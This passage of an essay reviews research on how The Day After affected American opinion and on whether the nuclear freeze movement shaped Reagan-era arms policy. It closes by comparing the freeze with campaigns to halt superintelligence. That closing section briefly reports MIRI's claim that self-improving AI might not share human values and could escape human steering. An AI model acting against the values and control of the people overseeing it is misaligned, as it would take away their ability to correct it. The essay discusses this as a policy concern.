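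Among the 19 people who returned the last questionnaire, the average anxiety score rose from 43.8 before the film to 55.5 just after it, then fell back to 42.2 three days later. The other 18 did not return it, and people who were still upset may have been less willing to answer more questions about the film. One participant who left the study earlier had written only "drained" on the form. The volunteers were also unusual because 13 of the 37 already took part in groups that raised awareness of nuclear war, but the film affected those 13 about as much as the others.

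Daniel and colleagues contrasted the calm with the panic reported after *The War of the Worlds*, a 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion that some listeners mistook for news. Weeks of publicity and the advertisement breaks made it clear that *The Day After* was fiction, and viewers had time to prepare themselves. However, an experiment by Baumann and colleagues, which Fiske cites, suggested that expecting to be upset made the film more upsetting. The warnings may have prevented shock while also giving people a reason to look for signs of distress in themselves.

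People also had less to learn from the film than the warnings implied. Most adults already expected to die if there was a nuclear war, and they had lived with that belief for years without panicking. A film that confirmed it gave them no new reason to panic.

### What changed and what stayed the same

Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed a sample of households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. In the second survey, respondents had nuclear war more on their minds, rated their chances of surviving one lower, and had less desire to survive it. Their emotional reactions to the idea of nuclear war had become more passive, and they were less confident that their own political actions could help prevent it. Schofield and Pavelchak called this pattern depressive. Yet respondents were also more likely to say they intended to take part in antinuclear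 activities, especially if they had watched the film. Many of the other changes also occurred among people who had not watched it.

Several studies found that the film and its publicity made people think about nuclear war. For their paper *The Day After*, Cross and Saxe (1984) surveyed 435 randomly chosen residents of the Boston area. According to Fiske, they were among several teams who found that viewers spent more time thinking about nuclear war. The increase was greater among less-educated viewers and faded within several weeks. In a cable television company's audience poll, viewers were far less likely to say they put the threat out of their minds.

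Studies by Feldman and Sigelman and by Oskamp and colleagues, which Fiske reviews, found that the film also made people more pessimistic about the aftermath, including whether there would be enough food, adequate shelters and medical care, how many people would survive and whether the country could be rebuilt. Oskamp and colleagues found that young and politically inexperienced viewers were especially likely to say they had learned a lot. Through the film, the physicians' argument about hospitals reached a far larger audience than any lecture could.

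*Attitudes about Arms Control and Effects of "The Day After"* (Nelson and Slem, 1984) compared students who watched the film with students who did not. The researchers gave 370 university students an 18-item questionnaire eight days before the broadcast and again ten days after it. The students did not know the purpose of the study, and the researchers waited until they had completed the second questionnaire to ask whether they had seen the film. Students who had watched became significantly more anxious about nuclear war and more convinced of its harmful effects, while the others did not. The film did not significantly change either group's attitude toward arms control.

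*Before and After "The Day After"* (Adams, 1984) reports a national telephone survey from the night of the broadcast, with 510 people interviewed before the film and 418 after it. The survey found no change in support for a mutual freeze, opposition to unilateral disarmament, or beliefs about how likely or severe a nuclear war would be. When people were asked whether a war was more likely under Reagan or under Walter Mondale, who was running for the Democratic nomination, the share who declined to pick either man rose from about 47 to 58 percent. With samples of this size, a difference that large would arise by chance less than once in 500 times.

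Adams's team interpreted this as a shift in Reagan's favor. The published article, *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986), called it a "rally-round-the-flag" effect, the tendency of people to support their president when they feel threatened. That is plausible, but someone who blames neither politician has not necessarily rallied to one of them. The film may have made nuclear war seem like a disaster that could happen under any leader. Some respondents may also have just heard Shultz speak.

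Other results are weaker or harder to interpret. *When Imagination Defies Television* (Steyaert, 1985) tested whether the film would make viewers less willing to work against nuclear war, because it frightened them without offering a clear way to remove the threat. The researchers questioned 63 undergraduates before and after the broadcast, along with 316 students who had not seen the film. Viewers came to feel more negative about nuclear weapons, while nonviewers became more favorable toward nuclear warfare. The researchers suggested that the publicity had made nonviewers think about the subject without the images that made it horrifying. The nonviewers' change may also have been due to chance, since the before-and-after comparison included so few students. *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war*, a University of Connecticut dissertation, found that watching the film had no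 effect on attitudes or behavior.

| Outcome | Evidence of change | Evidence of no change |
|---|---|---|
| Worry or anxiety | Rose among viewers in Nelson and Slem's study; rose during the film and faded within 72 hours in Daniel and colleagues' | Connecticut dissertation |
| Likelihood of war | Schofield and Pavelchak reported a change | Adams; most studies in Fiske's review |
| Expected survival | Fell in studies by Schofield and Pavelchak, Feldman and Sigelman, and Oskamp and colleagues | |
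| Policy views | Viewers felt more negative about nuclear weapons in Steyaert's study | Adams; Nelson and Slem; about a dozen others in Fiske's review |
| Efficacy | Fell in Schofield and Pavelchak's study | Adams; Fiske's review |
| Intended activism | Rose in Schofield and Pavelchak's study | Connecticut dissertation |
| Actual activism | More people asked antinuclear groups for information | No surge of protest in Fiske's review or Crossen and colleagues' study |

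An earlier film had much the same effect. In 1970 Granberg and Faye found that watching *Hiroshima-Nagasaki: 1945* made viewers more anxious and less willing to survive a nuclear war but did not change their views on nuclear policy. This similarity makes it less likely that the results for *The Day After* came only from the unusual circumstances of its broadcast.

### Why the freeze gained no measurable support

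In Nelson and Slem's first questionnaire, students' attitudes toward arms control were related to how destructive they thought a war would be, what they thought about Soviet intentions, and how much they cared about American superiority in weapons. The film provided evidence only about the destruction. Nelson and Slem concluded that it did not change attitudes toward arms control because it did not affect the other beliefs those attitudes depended on.

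Two families on the *MacNeil/Lehrer NewsHour* agreed about which policy *The Day After* favored, but each judged the film by the opinion it already held. Both had demonstrated about nuclear weapons in the months before, the Bartons for a freeze and the Levys for deterrence. The Bartons thought the film would shake people out of complacency and make them active. The Levys thought it was propaganda to get Americans to disarm.

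Most Americans already favored a mutual freeze, so there was also little room for support to grow. If 77 percent were in favor before the broadcast and the film converted one in ten of the rest, support would have risen by only

*0.10 × 23 = 2.3 percentage points*

The margin of error for the difference between Adams's two samples was about 5 points at that level of support, so Adams could easily have missed a change of 2.3 points. In a television audience of 100 million, a change of that size would be more than two million converts.

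The other studies make a large change unlikely. Suppose the film had converted one in five of the people who did not yet support a freeze. A survey like Adams's would still have had about a 60 percent chance of missing it. But if ten independent surveys of the same quality had looked for the change, the chance that all ten would miss it would be

*0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.6 percent*

Many of the studies were smaller than Adams's or used students, so the true figure is higher. The evidence is enough to reject the claim that the film converted large numbers of viewers, but not to show that it persuaded nobody.

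Later accounts give the film more credit. An article carried by KION, a California television station, says the broadcast influenced public opinion to an almost unimaginable degree by today's standards. It discusses a book by David Craig whose subtitle says the film helped end the Cold War. People may remember the film as influential because nearly everyone they knew was talking about it. The surveys show that people were thinking about the subject, but not that the film moved them toward supporting a freeze. The film could still have influenced a few powerful viewers, which a survey of the public would not reveal.

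### Separating the film from its publicity

The effect of a single broadcast is hard to measure because researchers cannot rerun the same month without it. They have to compare viewers with nonviewers, or people before and after the broadcast, and either comparison can mislead.

People chose whether to watch the film, and the Connecticut dissertation found that those who felt more control over political events were more likely to do so. A survey taken only after the broadcast would therefore have found a stronger sense of control among viewers than nonviewers, and researchers might have credited the film with producing it. Cross and Saxe also thought that viewers may have had a powerful experience because they expected one. Questioning the same people before and after the broadcast accounts for initial differences between viewers and nonviewers, but it can't rule out that viewers were also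 readier to change.

Nonviewers were not cut off from the film either. They read about it, heard their friends discuss it and saw news reports on the controversy. An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose viewers' average worry on a five-point scale rises from 2.5 to 3.1, while nonviewers' rises from 2.3 to 2.7. The usual calculation subtracts one change from the other:

*effect of watching = (3.1 − 2.5) − (2.7 − 2.3) = 0.2*

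The other 0.4 of the viewers' increase could have come from publicity, which reached both groups. A researcher who reports only the 0.2 will conclude that the film had little effect, though the film and its publicity together may have had three times that effect. Fiske reports that Oskamp and colleagues attributed the temporary rise in attention to the media coverage rather than the film itself.

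World events could have affected both groups too. On November 23, three days after the broadcast, Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks on missiles in Europe as the first new American missiles arrived in West Germany. This gave people a good reason to become more worried between mid-November and early December, whether or not they had watched the film. But Nelson and Slem's nonviewers lived through the same two and a half weeks without becoming significantly more anxious, so the news cannot easily explain the viewers' anxiety.

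The timing of the first interview may explain why researchers disagree about efficacy. Adams's team took its "before" measurement on the night of the broadcast, after weeks of controversy. If the publicity had already discouraged people, their confidence would be low in both of Adams's samples and he would find no change. Schofield and Pavelchak first interviewed people two weeks earlier and would have caught more of the decline. Even those interviews came after *Time* and *Newsweek* had covered the film in October. Fiske's review came out three years before Schofield and Pavelchak's 1989 article and relied mostly on unpublished studies, so its statement that efficacy did not change should not be treated as final.

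The timing of the follow-up interviews also matters. Adams's second set took place within hours of the film, before people had talked it over at work or decided to do anything. A gap of ten days or two weeks was long enough for that, but too short to show whether the film changed anyone permanently. Six months after the broadcast, *The New York Times* spoke to high school students in New York and Chicago. Two of their answers show only that reactions varied. One student said the film had something to do with a plan to vote on the nuclear issue that fall. Another said his friends thought it was a "flop" and had stopped talking about it after a few days.

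### From watching to acting

Schofield and Pavelchak's results do not fit Witte's theory well. After watching the film, their respondents expected a war to be worse than they had before and were less confident that they could help prevent it. Witte expects people to avoid the subject under these conditions, but the respondents were more likely to say they intended to act. Steyaert's prediction of a decline follows the same logic, and the reported results do not clearly support it.

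If people add their beliefs together, as Rogers found, a rise in perceived severity could outweigh a modest fall in efficacy. The averages may also combine two kinds of people. If 20 people in every 100 resolve to do much more, while the other 80 feel somewhat more helpless and change no plans, average intention will rise and average efficacy will fall, even though nobody has become both more helpless and more determined. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to check whether the people who lost confidence were the same ones who formed new intentions.

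Stating an intention also takes no effort, and people who have just watched a city burn may feel they ought to say they will act. Their actions were more limited. Fiske reports that people called an antinuclear number they had seen on television and contacted PSR and other groups, but mainly to ask for information. They did not flood Congress, the White House or the newspapers with protests. Overpeck cites a newspaper report that the White House received so many calls that its operators needed a day to count them. ABC counted about 1,000 calls, most of them favorable. With an audience of 100 million, that is about one call per 100,000 viewers.

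The film therefore had more effect on the early steps from fear to action than on the later ones. It got people's attention and made the threat seem more severe, and some viewers formed an intention to act or looked for information. But as Fiske notes, the film addressed neither policy nor the efficacy of political action, so it gave viewers no reason to think that citizens could influence their governments or that a particular policy would make war less likely.

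Viewers in the cable company's poll said they had stopped pushing the threat out of their minds, yet no surge of activism followed. This is also a problem for the theory that people were inactive because they had numbed themselves. However, the film did not test Macy's method. The freeze groups' viewing parties came closer to it, and they also gave people something to do. The main studies did not compare people at these parties with people who watched alone, so they don't show whether a frightening film works better with a recommended action. Even that comparison would have been hard to interpret, because people who accept an invitation from a freeze group are likely to be sympathetic already.

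A national survey is also a poor way to count recruits to a movement. If one viewer in 10,000 had joined a local freeze group, the movement would have gained 10,000 activists, and Adams would probably not have interviewed any of them. Crossen and colleagues therefore looked at contacts with antinuclear groups as well as calls to the White House, Congress, ABC and counseling services. They concluded that the film had not mobilized a new campaign against nuclear weapons. PSR believed that more people now wanted to learn about the issue and become active, but its position paper cited no supporting research.

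## Whether the freeze movement changed nuclear policy

Congress never enacted a nuclear freeze, and the United States and the Soviet Union never agreed to one. But the Reagan administration opened arms talks earlier than it had intended. In December 1987 Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished the missiles that millions of Europeans had protested against. Historians disagree about how much the protesters contributed to the talks and the treaty. They also define success differently, since putting arms control on a government's agenda, changing its policy and making war less likely are separate achievements.

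### The votes in Congress

In June 1982 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee rejected a freeze and endorsed Reagan's proposal to cut American and Soviet warheads by a third, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Senate committee kills nuclear-freeze proposal* (1982) reports. The House Foreign Affairs Committee backed a freeze that month by 26 votes to 9. Seven Republicans voted for it, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *House panel, bucking Reagan, backs A-freeze*.

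When the resolution reached the full House on August 5, Reagan's allies offered a substitute. The Congressional Research Service (1982) explains that the original called for an immediate negotiated freeze, while the substitute called for one only after both countries had sharply reduced their strategic forces to equal levels. The United States could keep building new missiles until then, which might take years. Reagan lobbied members by telephone and wrote in his diary that his side had won 204 to 202.

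If one member had switched sides, the vote would have tied and the substitute would have failed. The woman in Ohio could have decided the outcome if her letter had persuaded a wavering representative, but the vote settled only the wording of a resolution that Reagan could have vetoed.

The House took up the freeze again in 1983, and in March its supporters defeated attempts to weaken the resolution, once by only 215 to 209, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Decks cleared for N-arms freeze plea*. The House passed it by 278 to 149 on May 4, after 42 hours of debate, but by then opponents had changed it considerably. The final text, which Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 83* summarizes, called on negotiators to pursue an immediate freeze but also to decide when and how to achieve one. It let the United States modernize and deploy weapons until both countries had ratified an agreement, and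 it exempted the missiles NATO planned to station in Europe. Under a late amendment, any freeze would end if reductions did not follow within a reasonable time.

The House Republican leader, Bob Michel, said that "the pure 'freeze' has lost" (Mackay, *The nuclear freeze resolution*). Reagan welcomed the amendment on reductions but called the rest of the resolution internally inconsistent and refused to support it (Reagan Library, 1983). NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts* nevertheless called the vote a victory for the movement and a defeat for the president. Within weeks Congress approved money for the MX, a new long-range missile with ten warheads, and a member could vote for both the missile and the resolution without contradicting the resolution.

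The Senate never passed a freeze. On October 31, 1983, it defeated Senator Edward Kennedy's freeze proposal 58 to 40, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* (1983). It signaled support instead for Reagan's "build-down," in which each side would retire more warheads than it added. Kennedy tried again in October 1984 to win approval for a freeze, this time by attaching it to a bill on the public debt, and lost 55 to 42, according to Voteview's *98th Congress > Senate > Vote 654*.

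Congress had more effect when it voted on money. In December 1982 both houses held up funds for producing the MX. Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983), in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, credit the freeze movement and write that no modern president had ever before lost a vote on an important weapons appropriation. Cortright (2022), in *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now*, says a five-year lobbying campaign that ran alongside the freeze campaign helped cut the planned number of MX missiles from 200 to 50. That meant 1,500 fewer warheads:

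*150 missiles × 10 warheads = 1,500*

The MX was the kind of accurate missile that had worried Forsberg most. Lobbyists also worked for a ban on nuclear tests, which was part of her proposal. In 1986 the House voted 268 to 148 for a nonbinding resolution urging Reagan to resume test-ban talks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The House : Test-Ban Treaty*. Cortright reports that after several years of effort both houses cut off money for testing.

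These measures did not bind the Soviet Union, so they were not the mutual freeze that voters had supported. But the president could not ignore them as he could a resolution, because he needed money from Congress to buy missiles. Cortright led SANE, an older disarmament group that lobbied against the MX, so he had a stake in the campaign's reputation. Even so, he and others can make a stronger case for the movement's influence from these measures than from the votes on the freeze itself.

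### Reagan's missile shield and the 1984 election

In March 1983, while the House was debating the freeze, Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research program on defenses that could destroy Soviet missiles in flight. In *A Force to be Reckoned With*, Maar uses White House files to argue that SDI helped defeat the freeze movement. The physicist Edward Teller had written to Reagan in July 1982 that such technology would be "a uniquely effective reply" to people who wanted a freeze. A Heritage Foundation writer predicted that missile defense would turn the movement "inside out."

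The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) competed with the freeze for the support of people who feared nuclear war. It offered protection that did not depend on Soviet promises, so its supporters had a short answer to the question "What if they cheat?" It also required only approval from citizens. Its weakness was technical, since a shield that stopped 90 percent of 10,000 Soviet warheads would still let 1,000 through. Voters could want the shield without making that calculation.

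The letters show what SDI's backers hoped it would do to the freeze movement, but not that Reagan proposed it for that reason. Maar acknowledges that the idea suited Reagan's dislike of nuclear weapons. SDI didn't destroy public support for a freeze, which still averaged 72 percent in polls from 1983. It may have done more to make Reagan acceptable to people who wanted a freeze than to reduce that support.

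All the major Democratic candidates for president endorsed the freeze in 1984, including the nominee, Walter Mondale. Reagan beat him with 59 percent of the popular vote. If voters held the same views as the adults polled in 1983, the share who favored a freeze and still chose Reagan was at least

*72 + 59 − 100 = 31 percent*

Mondale's defeat shows that the freeze movement could not get enough of its supporters to vote on the issue, but it is weak evidence of what Americans thought of the freeze itself. A president has less reason to change his missile policy if he knows that people who disagree with it will vote for him anyway.

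Maar blames the campaign's decline on its growth as well as on SDI. As the campaign moved from town meetings to Washington, it came to depend on politicians who used its popularity and then weakened its proposal. Members of Congress introduced freeze resolutions earlier than the organizers had planned. In September 1983 the Soviet Union also shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into its airspace, which made Moscow even harder to trust.

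In *Institutionalizing Dissent*, Meyer (1993) looks for the cause in how American political institutions cope with dissent, and argues that conventional politics absorbed the movement. Protesters who get a hearing in Congress have a reason to stop demonstrating and start lobbying, and lobbyists have to accept compromises that can get through a committee. The history of the House resolution fits this explanation well. In a later work, however, Meyer writes that antinuclear campaigns helped constrain nuclear testing, some weapons systems and spending.

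In *Freeze!*, Maar writes that Reagan's victory did "irreparable damage" to the campaign. Cortright thinks this exaggerates the decline, because SANE and other groups kept gaining members after 1984. Maar and Cortright are partly describing different things, because the Freeze Campaign lost momentum and later merged with SANE, while many of its supporters kept working against the MX missile and nuclear tests.

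### Getting the administration to negotiate

Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's secretary of defense, told Catholic bishops that the administration would not negotiate seriously until the United States had rearmed, which he thought would take eight years. *The Peace Movement Won the INF Treaty*, Cortright's article in The Nation, points out that American and Soviet negotiators nevertheless met in the fall of 1981.

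The American freeze campaign probably didn't cause those first talks, which dealt with missiles in Europe. In March 1982, months after the talks began, 43 percent of people in a *Newsweek* poll hadn't heard of the campaign. West European governments had more influence, because they had to host the new missiles and crowds were demonstrating against the missiles. Wittner, in *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, describes how Reagan agreed in May 1981 to give negotiation and deployment equal weight, after the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, told him that talks were politically necessary. Reagan later recalled that Secretary of State Alexander Haig had wanted talks fairly soon, partly because of public feeling in West Germany and other European countries.

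The freeze movement more plausibly influenced talks on long-range weapons, for which Reagan set out his proposals in May 1982. By then the White House was watching the movement closely. In April his national security adviser, William Clark, wrote that the freeze might be the administration's most important national security "opportunity and challenge." By the end of May officials had set up a group to oppose the freeze. James Cicconi, an aide to the chief of staff, advised adopting the "freeze language" to win "the propaganda battle."

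These memos are strong evidence that protest got officials' attention, but weaker evidence that it changed policy, because several propose keeping the policy and describing it differently. The substitute that passed the House in August 1982 fits Cicconi's advice, since it kept the word "freeze" and put Reagan's reductions first. *Nuclear Freeze in a Cold War* (2018), a review of William Knoblauch's book of the same name, describes his study of how the administration adjusted its behavior to antinuclear opinion. His position falls between the two usual ones, that the movement forced Reagan into arms control against his will and that it failed because it missed many of its goals.

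In *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation*, Knopf (1998) used multivariate analysis to estimate how closely protest was associated with American decisions to seek strategic arms talks across the Cold War, after accounting for other factors. He found that protest was a significant source of those decisions, and his case studies supported this finding.

This is better evidence than a single president's memos, but the United States decided to seek such talks only a few times during the Cold War, so the analysis can't separate many possible causes. People also protest most when weapons programs are growing and relations are bad, and those conditions may worry allies and members of Congress even without protests.

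Knopf (2018), in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, draws a narrower conclusion than Cortright or Wittner. In Knopf's account, the freeze movement made the administration start negotiating with the Soviet Union earlier than it had intended and speed up work on its own proposals. Protesters had little influence over the terms once negotiations began, but they could matter again at the end by helping a president win Senate approval for a treaty.

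This supports the belief that collective action could influence the government, although the government moved toward its own policy rather than a freeze. People who signed the petition had some success if they wanted Reagan to negotiate, but not if they wanted to stop warhead production.

### Reagan's diary and his change of tone

Some accounts say *The Day After* played a large part in Reagan's turn toward negotiation. He watched a tape of the film at Camp David on October 10, 1983, six weeks before the broadcast. Reagan wrote in *Diary Entry* that it was very effective and "left me greatly depressed." Writers who quote those words often leave out the reaction he recorded next, that the country had to do all it could "to have a deterrent" and to see that there was never a nuclear war.

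After watching *The Day After*, Reagan feared nuclear war as much as freeze supporters did, but he took the film as support for the arms buildup they opposed. On November 18, 1983, he called it "anti-nuke" propaganda and planned to have Secretary of State George Shultz use it to show "why we must keep on doing what we're doing."

Reagan's November 18 entry, also in *Diary Entry*, mentions two other things that could have affected him more than the film. Weinberger and General John Vessey had briefed him on American plans in the event of a nuclear attack, which he called "a most sobering experience." He also wrote that Soviet leaders were so "paranoid about being attacked" that the United States should tell them it had no such intention, and he was discussing with Shultz how to open channels to them. The film may have made the briefing more vivid to him, but their effects can't be separated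 using the diary.

Reagan's public tone changed in January 1984. In a speech that month he imagined an American couple and a Soviet couple talking about their children and their jobs. In his State of the Union address he said that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought." Cortright credits the freeze movement with creating the political climate for this shift. An election was ten months away, and Reagan's advisers had worried since 1982 about losing Catholic voters over nuclear weapons. But Reagan also had a reason of his own, because the first new missiles had arrived in Europe and he could offer talks without appearing to give in to protesters or to Moscow.

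Reagan had begun to soften his language before the film came out. In April 1982, when activists held a week of events about the effects of nuclear war, he said that his "heart and soul" were in sympathy with people who talked about its horrors. This makes it less likely that the film was the main cause of the change, and more likely that pressure from the movement was. Some historians argue that he had wanted to abolish nuclear weapons all along. Maar says they neglect domestic politics and overstate how much nuclear policy Reagan made himself. The two views could both be right if Reagan already feared nuclear war and the movement gave him a political reason to say so.

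### The missiles that came to Europe and left again

In November 1981 Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which the Soviet Union would give up all its intermediate-range missiles and NATO, in return, would not deploy its new ones. European protesters had been carrying banners against both sides' missiles. Wittner reports that Richard Burt, a State Department official, told the British activist Mary Kaldor that the administration had got the idea from those banners.

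The officials who designed the offer did not expect it to succeed. Thomas Graham of the American arms control agency called it "a formula for stalemate," and a senior CIA official said that some of its designers had wanted a proposal the Soviet Union would reject. NATO could then deploy its missiles and blame Moscow. Weinberger hesitated at first because he feared the Soviets would accept.

The plan worked at first. Soviet leaders refused the zero option, and NATO began deploying its missiles in November 1983 despite some of the largest demonstrations in postwar Europe. At a 1986 summit in Iceland, Gorbachev signaled that he would accept the zero option, and the 1987 treaty removed both sides' intermediate-range missiles.

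Because the offer hardly changed, it is useful to compare the years when Soviet leaders refused it with the years when they accepted:

| | Soviet leaders refused (1981–83) | Gorbachev accepted (1986–87) |
|---|---|---|
| American proposal | Zero option | Zero option |
| New American missiles in Europe | None until November 1983 | Deployed |
| Soviet leader | Brezhnev, then Andropov | Gorbachev |
| Street protest | At its height | Past its height |

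Protest alone can't easily explain why Soviet leaders changed their minds, since it was strongest while they were still refusing. The arrival of the American missiles and Gorbachev's rise to power are more plausible explanations, and historians who credit Reagan's buildup emphasize the missiles. Griffith (2025) argues in *Dreams for a Decade* that by stationing hundreds of missiles in Western Europe, the Reagan administration created the bargaining chips it later traded for Soviet missiles. If protesters had stopped the deployment, Gorbachev would have received less in return for giving up his own missiles.

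The American missiles were not enough either. Soviet negotiators walked out when they arrived, and Moscow did not accept the zero option in the 16 months before Gorbachev took power. His commitment to disarmament and domestic reform was probably necessary too. Since the missiles and Gorbachev were both in place by 1985, the record can't show whether he would have agreed without the missiles.

The historian Stephanie Freeman, drawing on archives in the United States and Europe, argues that activists influenced both the US and Soviet governments. She says they hastened Reagan's entry into talks, helped shift the two sides from limiting weapons to reducing them, and influenced Gorbachev's decision to seek a separate agreement on intermediate-range missiles. Griffith, who reviewed her book, calls it persuasive and well researched but thinks it exaggerates the activists' part. He points out that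 the Reagan administration rejected the freeze movement's goals and strategy, and that it also had military reasons for wanting the intermediate-range treaty, including the removal of missiles that threatened allied bases.

Activists could also reach Moscow without going through Reagan. Knopf refers readers to Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* for the history of Western groups' relationships with influential people in the Soviet Union. Evangelista particularly emphasizes scientists who knew Soviet reformers. This kind of influence could work without millions of signatures, but only if the Soviet leader would listen to the reformers, and Gorbachev's predecessors showed much less interest in doing so.

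Wittner makes the strongest claim for the movements, concluding that modern arms control and disarmament measures "have resulted primarily" from a worldwide citizens' campaign. The history of the zero option supports a weaker claim. Protesters supplied an idea, and their pressure gave the administration a reason to adopt it. They did not choose the negotiating strategy or bring Gorbachev to power. But if the administration had instead proposed a ceiling on missiles, Gorbachev might have accepted one, and some of the missiles would have stayed.

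The European movements failed to stop the missile deployment in 1983 but later got what many of their banners had asked for. This confused German activists whom Cortright met after the treaty. The European movements also had an advantage that American marchers lacked, because NATO could not put missiles in West Germany without a government there that would accept them. An American president therefore had to worry about West German opinion.

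A freeze in 1982 would have kept the American missiles out of Europe but left the Soviet ones in place. The INF Treaty removed both and included on-site inspections of a kind no earlier arms treaty had. For this class of weapons, the treaty was better than a freeze by the movement's own standards, though Forsberg had meant reductions to follow the freeze.

### Whether war became less likely

Settling who deserves credit for the INF Treaty would not show how much the treaty reduced the risk of nuclear war. It removed missiles that could reach their targets within minutes, which gave leaders more time to check a warning that might be false, but it left most of both countries' warheads in place. Relations between Washington and Moscow were also improving, and that may have reduced the risk more than the treaty did. High school seniors worried much less about nuclear war by the end of the decade,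 but this does not show how much the danger had fallen.

As an invented example, suppose the protests raised the chance of a treaty from 40 to 60 percent, and the treaty cut the risk of war by a tenth. The expected reduction from the protests would be

*(0.6 − 0.4) × 0.1 = 2 percent of the risk*

Memos and diaries can help historians estimate how much protest raised the chance of a treaty, but not how much a treaty cut the risk of war, because that depends on wars that did not happen.

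Protest may also have delayed the treaty. As long as Soviet leaders could hope that European protests would stop the American missiles, they had little reason to give up their own in exchange. Cortright writes that the Soviet refusal undercut the peace movement, but the movement's strength may have encouraged the refusal. This is only a possibility without records of what Soviet leaders expected from the protests.

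Knopf speculates that protest might have made war less likely in a less direct way. Leaders have to learn what nuclear weapons do and draw their own conclusions about how to avoid using them. When protesters put arms control on the agenda, officials have to write briefing papers and hold meetings, and leaders spend more time thinking about the danger. He adds that there is some evidence that the freeze movement drew out Reagan's own antinuclear feelings. But Reagan's reaction to *The Day After* is a reason not to assume that a leader who thinks harder about nuclear war will reach the conclusion activists want.

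### Arms control in 2026

Many of the limits that followed the 1980s are gone. The United States withdrew from the INF Treaty in 2019, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026) note in *(Just Like) New START is Over* that the two countries then had no bilateral limit on such weapons for the first time in decades. They also mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two countries talked.

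Six months later there was no new agreement. Russia had offered to keep the treaty's main limits for a time (Kommersant, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026), but the United States wanted a better agreement that included China. In late September a Kremlin spokesman said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

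On November 19, 2026, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought." Reagan and Gorbachev had made the same vow in 1985 (Croucher, 2026, *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*), and a treaty followed two years later. The 2026 declaration promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date and no limits on weapons, according to Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). China has long resisted formal nuclear talks, arguing that its arsenal is far smaller than those of the United States and Russia.

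## The case for applying the freeze precedent to AI warnings

People who warn of AI catastrophe often compare it with nuclear war, and some point to the freeze campaign as evidence that citizens can influence governments on such a large danger. The comparison can be useful even if AI is less dangerous than nuclear weapons, because in both cases a frightened citizen can do little except work through politics.

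### Why nuclear war is a closer model than climate change

Most of these warnings are about superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at almost every mental task. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group in Berkeley, California, argues that superintelligence could arrive suddenly. In *The AI Doc* (2026), a set of answers to viewers of a documentary, MIRI describes AI systems that improve themselves without human engineers, and says people might be using ChatGPT as normal one day and sharing the world with a superintelligence the next. MIRI thinks that such a system would probably not share human values and that nobody currently knows how to steer it.

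If MIRI is right, governments would have to act before the harm began, as they would with a nuclear war. Climate change, by contrast, gets slightly worse with each ton of carbon dioxide, so governments that act late can still prevent some of the damage.

Climate campaigns can also offer households something to do. A family might cut its emissions by two tons a year by driving less, whatever its neighbors or the government do. Canceling a chatbot subscription, by contrast, takes perhaps $20 a month from a company that spends billions on computers, and the company will go on training its next system.

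A few companies, mostly American and Chinese, build the most capable AI. Washington and Beijing could therefore cover much of the danger with one agreement, as Washington and Moscow could in 1982. Many campaigners want that agreement to be a halt that each side can verify. Governments can't halt carbon emissions in the same way, because homes, farms and factories nearly everywhere produce them.

This contrast applies only to climate messages about personal consumption. Climate campaigners also lobby for laws and treaties, and Common Dreams' *The Nuclear Freeze Campaign Prevented an Apocalypse, So Can the Climate Movement* (2015) recommended the freeze to them as a model.

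### What the campaigns ask for

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that 70 percent of 1,001 American voters polled that July agreed with the statement. But the statement named no policy, so voters could only agree with it.

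Other campaigns did make a specific demand. According to EA Crux Project's *Pause Advocacy*, more than 30,000 people signed a March 2023 letter asking companies to stop training their most powerful systems for six months, and the companies ignored it. In October 2025 more than 700 people, including Nobel laureates, signed the Statement on Superintelligence, asking for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it would be safe. The month before, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI had argued for an international halt in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

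PauseAI, a protest group founded in 2023, wants an international treaty and an AI safety agency. It tries to strengthen the belief that *our action moves governments*. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* describes a member of the European Parliament who agreed with the group but said she could not act without public support. PauseAI had organized in more than 15 countries on about $600,000, but it had only thousands of supporters and volunteers, compared with the freeze petition's 2.3 million signatures.

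The most detailed request is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, lists what it would do:

- ban the development and deployment of superintelligence
- pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place
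- punish violations with up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons
- commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence

As with the freeze, a citizen can support the bill without technical knowledge. "It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down,'" Sanders said in an interview for Cappelletti (2026), *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. The sponsors' summary covers AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Applying the bill would be harder than supporting it, because regulators would have to decide which systems fit that description, much as negotiators once had to decide which Soviet aircraft were heavy bombers.

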